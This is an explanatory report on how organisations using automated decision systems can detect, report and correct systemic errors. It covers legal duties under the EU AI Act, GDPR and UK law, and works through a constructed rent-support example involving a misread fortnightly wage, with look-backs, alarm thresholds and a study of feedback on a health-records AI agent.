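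Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but not to a new decision. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has also given people a right to human intervention and to contest the result when a decision is made without human involvement. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the GDPR's right to an explanation by ruling that people are entitled to know which of their personal data an automated decision used and how. The case concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check.

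The UK's 2025 Act changed the UK version of these rules from February 2026 to allow more kinds of fully automated decision. Organisations must tell people about significant fully automated decisions and let them make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as fully automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. If a caseworker accepted every refusal without opening the file, that might not count as meaningful involvement, so the applicant could still be entitled to a proper review.

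Canada's directive requires departments to explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. The US memorandum requires agencies to offer people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, gave people a chance to correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect, so the 2024 text may not match what businesses there have to do now.

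### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. Providers under the AI Office's supervision report to that office instead. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
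- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider has to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or probably did, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a critical infrastructure failure or a widespread infringement. A deployer that identifies a serious incident has to inform the provider immediately, and then the authority.

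The 48 wrong refusals might not have to be reported. Losing rent support can be disastrous for a family, but the agency would have to show a link to one of the four kinds of harm. The case for reporting would be stronger if most people paid fortnightly shared a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, because the fault might then amount to indirect discrimination and so breach fundamental rights law.

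The deadline also does not speed up detection. If nobody notices the fault for nine months, the agency will have wrongly refused 432 people before the 15 days begin.

The cause of an incident can be difficult to establish because different parties hold different evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the hypothetical example of an AI assistant that steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can examine its logs but not the inside of the model, while the provider can check whether the model's training data caused the problem. A regulator may see only the assistant's outputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun find no standard procedure for providers to disclose their evidence to firms or regulators.

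The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 (*AI Act*, 2025). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission accepted comments until 7 November and expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. That timetable predates the Omnibus, and the Commission appears not to have issued a final version since.

### Whether the rules require a search for systemic errors

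These duties mostly concern individual decisions or the system's general performance. To find and repair a systemic error, an organisation may also need to analyse complaints as a group, check decisions that nobody disputed and reopen past cases.

| Rules | Analyse complaints together | Sample undisputed decisions | Reopen past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not explicitly; providers have to analyse performance data | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |
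| Australian standard, Statement 38 | Nearly; monitoring typically includes analysis for recurring harms | Not explicitly; agencies have to test periodically | Not explicitly |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Not explicitly; agencies have to seek feedback | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Not explicitly; ministers can require organisations to report how many complaints they receive | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |
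| Canada's directive | Not explicitly; departments have to monitor outcomes | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |

Australia's standard comes closest to requiring organisations to aggregate complaints, because an agency that collects complaints and analyses its data for recurring harms would probably have to compare them. The British power to demand complaint totals is much weaker. In the constructed example, where a quarter of the people wrongly refused complain, the total rises only from 60 to 72 complaints a month, and a regulator would learn very little from that total alone.

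General wording can still constrain providers. A provider that ignored hundreds of similar complaints would struggle to claim that it analysed performance "systematically" under Article 72. General wording also suits a law that covers very different organisations. Checking 77 refusals gives a 95% chance of finding one of the agency's errors, but 77 would be too many for an employer that rejects 50 applicants a year. Instead of setting a fixed number, legislators could require each organisation to sample some undisputed decisions and justify how many it checks.

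Without such a requirement, the rent-support agency could plausibly follow the rules and still miss the fault. It could keep its logs for six months, put a trained caseworker in charge of oversight and explain each refusal on request. It could also correct the recorded income of everyone who complained, but the 36 people a month who did not complain would still have no support.

The largest omission is a duty to reopen past cases. Article 20 of the AI Act, which also applies to Annex III systems from December 2027, requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act's requirements, and to inform deployers. These steps protect future applicants, but the article does not require a look-back, which is a search of past decisions for everyone the error affected. Other laws may give those people a claim to money they lost, but many of them don't know they have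 one.

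## How do the three sources work together, from first signal to correction?

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of serious failures in AI services, divides the response to a failure into detection, diagnosis, mitigation and a postmortem, where staff draw lessons from it. These steps are enough when a service crashes, because it works again once repaired. The rent-support agency, however, still has to carry out a look-back after a repair and pay the people it wrongly refused.

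| Step | Who acts | Evidence needed | The step ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Staff who run the charts, the complaints desk or file reviews | A figure past its alarm level, or one severe case | The signal is on a shared list with a date and an owner |
| Triage | A coordinator at the agency | Recent software changes; the possible harm | The coordinator sets a severity level and a deadline, or closes the signal with a written reason |
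| Link to decision records | A data analyst | Case numbers | Every case in the signal has its record, or is on a list of missing records |
| Test for a common cause | The analyst and the provider | Replay results; original documents such as payslips | One cause explains the cases, or the test rules it out |
| Containment | A manager with authority to stop automatic refusals | A plausible cause | The fault can't harm anyone new |
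| Correction | The provider | An example that reproduces the fault | The new version changes the faulty decisions and no others |
| Look-back | The agency | The audit log, back to the first faulty decision | Staff have recalculated every decision the fault could have affected |
| Remedy | The agency | The list from the look-back | The agency has paid each person and explained why, or recorded its attempts to reach them |
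| New check | The agency and the provider | The old, faulty version | The check raises an alarm when it runs on that version |

### Three signals about one wage field

In the constructed example, the provider installs the update on 1 June. By late June, the over-representation test has flagged complaints from applicants paid fortnightly. On 30 June, the control chart shows their refusal rate at 36%, far above the chart's limit. But the service desk saves the test result for a quarterly report, and the analyst who keeps the chart assumes a large employer has raised wages. At the end of August, a reviewer who checks 20 random refusals a month opens a file that records a payslip for 800 a fortnight as a weekly income of 800. (Three months of such checks have about a 90% chance of including at least one wrong refusal.) She tells the coordinator, who asks the other teams whether they have noticed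 anything about wages.

The agency had two strong signals after one month but did nothing for another two months, during which it wrongly refused another 96 people. Delays at this point seem common. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic papers, tool websites and other sources, and found that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do much of the investigating. The most frequently reported difficulty was finding which component had failed (31 sources), followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills (30). A shared list of signals might have helped the 96 people, though better detection would not have.

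The coordinator now has to decide how urgent the signal is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that there is no standard classification of AI incidents, so the agency needs its own severity levels. The rise began at the time of the update, and people may be losing their homes, so she gives the signal the highest level.

About 40 of the complaints since June came from applicants paid fortnightly. The analyst links these complaints to their decision records and finds that the weekly income equals the fortnightly wage in every record. Replaying three months of logged inputs through the old version changes 144 decisions, all for applicants paid fortnightly, and a few payslips confirm that the old version was right.

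### Containment before proof

The rent-support agency can protect new applicants without waiting for the replay. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which concerns security incidents, suggests that deployers may need to disable an affected application while providers repair a model or return to a safe earlier version. The agency can stop the software from refusing anyone paid fortnightly and send those 72 cases a month to caseworkers, which would take 36 hours at half an hour a file. If it had done this from 30 June, when it had only a suspicion, it could have prevented the 96 later refusals.

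Returning to the old version would be quicker, but the update may have contained other changes the agency needs, such as a new income limit. Before installing a corrected version, the provider should run it on the 30,000 applications since June. It should change the 144 wrong refusals and leave the other 29,856 decisions unchanged.

### The look-back and the payments

In those three months, 600 applicants were paid fortnightly and the agency refused 216 of them. Staff halve each recorded weekly income and apply the limit again. They find that the agency should have approved 144 of the 216 and was right to refuse the other 72. If they had started from the complaints, they would have found only 36 of the 144.

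The search should start from the first faulty decision, not the first complaint. The installation date is a good guess for when the fault began, but staff should also recalculate some earlier months in case it is older. They also need the printer's list of refusal letters to find applicants whose records are missing from the log.

A look-back may have to include people whom the system approved. If the amount of support depended on income, the other 384 applicants paid fortnightly would have received too little. If instead everyone approved receives 200 a month, the agency owes three payments to each of the 48 people refused in June, two to each person refused in July and one to each person refused in August. That makes 288 payments, or 57,600.

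It should make these payments without asking for a new application. If it only invited people to reapply, and a quarter did so, 108 of the 144 would still have nothing. Back payments don't reverse an eviction or cover the interest on a loan, so the letter should include a question about other losses.

Finally, the agency adds a check that compares each weekly income with the wage and pay frequency, and the provider adds a fortnightly wage to the tests it runs before each release. Both should run their new checks on the faulty version to see whether they catch the original error. The agency should also stop holding complaint results for a quarterly report.

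### Removing one source at a time

If the audit log had not contained pay frequency, nobody could have sorted the complaints by it, replayed the decisions correctly or listed the 144 people affected. The agency would still have received the complaints, and the reviewer would still have found the doubled wage. Complaints and random checks would have identified about 38 of the 144. To find the other 106, the agency would have had to request payslips from almost all of the 3,744 people it refused in those months.

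Losing the complaints would have mattered less, since the control chart raised an alarm about a week later. But it did so only because somebody had chosen to chart pay frequency. With only a cumulative chart of all refusals, the alarm would have taken about five months. Complaints are also more valuable for errors present since launch, such as counting wages before tax.

Without file review, the agency might have ignored the other two signals until the quarterly report. Even after a replay, the provider could have argued that the update had corrected an old mistake, but the payslips showed that it had not.

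Research on hospitals, not AI, also suggests that one source is a poor substitute for another. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) started with 498 harmful events that reviewers had found in the records of 14 Dutch hospitals. They then looked for the same events in patients' complaints and legal claims and in staff's incident reports. Only 18 (3.6%) appeared in any of these, and only one appeared in both a complaint and a staff report. The complaints, claims and incident reports could still be useful, because most described something else. Of the 422 about patients in the sample, only 23 concerned one of the 498 events.

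A smaller study had a similar result. Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues (2008), in *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice*, used five methods with five family doctors and found 68 adverse events, none of them by more than one method.

### Setting alarm levels from costs

A low alarm level wastes staff time on false alarms, while a high one leaves faults in place for longer. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real. Ignoring the alarm costs p × C_miss on average, and investigating it wastes (1 − p) × C_false. It is therefore worth investigating when

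p > C_false/(C_false + C_miss).

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses this threshold to sort computer security alerts.

Suppose an investigation costs the agency 600 and each wrong refusal does 500 worth of harm. Missing the wage fault for another month then does 24,000 worth of harm (48 × 500), so the threshold is 600/24,600, or 1/41. The agency should investigate even if 39 out of 40 such alarms are false.

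The threshold depends on whose costs the agency counts. A wrong refusal deprives the applicant of support but saves the agency money. If the agency counts only its own paperwork, at 25 for each later correction, a missed month costs it 1,200 and the threshold rises to one in three.

The same costs can set the limits on a control chart. For alarms about single cases in a business process, *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) chooses the alarm threshold with the lowest total cost on a log of past cases. The agency has few past faults, so it could use a hypothetical fault instead. Suppose the agency keeps 100 charts, and once a year a smaller fault occurs that wrongly refuses 15 of the 200 fortnightly-paid applicants each month.

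| Limits | False alarms a year | Their cost | Average wrong refusals before the alarm | Their cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 54.6 | 32,800 | 17.6 | 8,800 | 41,600 |
| 3σ | 3.2 | 1,900 | 25.6 | 12,800 | 14,700 |
| 3.5σ | 0.6 | 400 | 35.0 | 17,500 | 17,900 |

The conventional 3σ limits are the cheapest of the three here. The 2σ limits would be cheaper if each wrong refusal caused more than about 3,900 worth of harm, and the 3.5σ limits would be cheaper if it caused less than about 170. The agency therefore needs only a rough estimate of this harm to choose sensibly.

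The table probably understates the harm from frequent false alarms. Naveed and colleagues report that badly set thresholds lead to alert fatigue, in which staff stop taking alerts seriously. With more than one false alarm a week, the agency might ignore the real one too. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026), which makes a similar calculation for industrial equipment, adds that real costs depend on when the first alarm comes. The table therefore counts wrong refusals up to the alarm, rather than only whether the fault was found.

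### Severe cases that cannot wait

Some errors are so harmful that one credible report should be enough to start an investigation. If ignoring a report could lead to a family losing its home, and the agency values that harm at 60,000, the threshold for investigating falls to about 1%, so waiting for 50 complaints would make no sense. Dai and colleagues also accept that some problems are not statistical.

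The agency needs a short list of conditions that send a case straight to the coordinator, such as a threatened eviction, a death or the disclosure of someone's private information. Intake staff should apply the list without judging whether the complaint is justified. A senior caseworker then checks the file the same day and, if in doubt, starts temporary payments. The coordinator separately asks whether the cause could affect others, and the signal should stay open until she has an answer, even if the case is settled sooner.

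Hyperscribe is an AI agent that listens to medical appointments and updates patients' electronic health records. A study of it reports that its makers set aside some types of problems for longer investigation, including "cross-patient data contamination", whose cause was unclear. If one patient's allergy appears in another's record, nobody should wait to see whether it happens more often in a particular group.

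### Feedback on an AI agent in health records

The Hyperscribe study gives a rare account of feedback leading to changes in a working system. (Of the 78 monitoring approaches and tools that Naveed and colleagues examined, only nine had an evaluation in live use.) Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, analysed 107 comments that clinicians made between September and December 2025. Staff linked each comment to an internal investigation record and sorted the outcomes into six categories:

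- improvement made, meaning a change to the software or its instructions
- customer input requested, when the problem was unclear
- customer education, when the system had worked as designed
- feature request created
- investigation issue created, for complex problems
- customization request, for one organisation's own needs

The paper doesn't give the share of comments that led to fixes. Its summary lists only 19 outcomes, including seven cases of customer education and six improvements. The improvements make up about a third of the listed outcomes but equal under 6% of the comments. Neither figure is a good measure of success, because one fix can resolve many complaints. For example, eight comments concerned words attributed to the wrong speaker, such as a father's psychiatric problems recorded as the patient's own. Engineers used the logs to trace this to the stage that turns a transcript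 into instructions, where the software's guidance on who was speaking was vague. They rewrote the guidance and changed the speech recognition service, and only two more such comments followed.

Reports of errors made up 78.6% of the comments in September and 30.0% in December, while positive remarks rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that the process works. But they don't give monthly totals, and the percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The percentages also describe the mix of comments, not how often the agent made mistakes. If clinicians had reported 11 errors in both months but added more praise and requests in December, the share of errors would still have fallen.

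The company also tested seven versions of the agent on 823 cases. The first four had median scores of 83–84%, despite changes to the instructions and data formats. The score rose to about 95% when the company switched to newer language models. Some of the more positive comments may therefore be due more to better models than to clinicians' feedback. But comments also revealed problems with the recording controls that these tests could not have detected.

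Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the study, and four of the nine authors were the company's employees or contractors. The comments came from early adopters, who may be unusually keen to help, and there was no comparison group. None of the six categories covers correcting notes already in patients' records, so the study provides evidence about fixing a system but not about a look-back at past cases.

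### Practical obstacles

The procedure depends on the agency being able to get the records it needs. Participants in NIST's workshops described how hard this can be when a system's logs are split between many machines. In the rent-support case, one company might hold the payslip, another the calculated income and a third the refusal letter. Rao and colleagues also report that suppliers treat much of the relevant information as proprietary, and that privacy promises to customers can prevent them from sharing logs. The agency has the most influence before it signs a contract, when it could insist on access to the logs, notice of every update and a working copy of earlier versions for replay.

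Participants also said that monitoring is expensive, particularly when it needs human reviewers, and that experts are hard to hire or train. One warned that an organisation with too few experts could develop "blind spots and overconfidence". Incentives make these problems worse, because suppliers may not build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them, and companies have little reason to publicise their own incidents.

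A more basic problem is that some organisations have no plan for what to do after an alarm. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

### Who should run the process

The deployer seems the best choice for the daily work because only it can reopen refusals, send cases to its own staff and pay what it owes.

However, a deployer may have too few cases to notice a fault. Suppose 20 agencies use the same software and each decides 500 of the 10,000 applications. Each agency has only ten applicants paid fortnightly, so the upper limit on its chart is about 43%, and a refusal rate of 36% would not trigger an alarm. The provider or a regulator could easily detect the fault by combining the agencies' figures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* similarly warns that providers and deployers may both be unable to detect some incidents with diffuse effects.

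Outside bodies can also act when an organisation ignores its own evidence, but they struggle to last. Dai and colleagues note that many third-party audits depend on foundation grants, and that UberCheats, a browser extension they say was once praised, no longer exists. Even people who run a successful project may not learn what it achieved. After a Mozilla Foundation study found that YouTube recommended videos its users regretted watching, YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

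A public regulator would have steadier funding and could demand records. It would not need to run the whole process, because the agency could send it the shared list of signals each month. It could then reopen any signal that the agency had closed without a good reason. In the example, the regulator would have learned in early July that two teams had raised alarms about the same 200 applicants.
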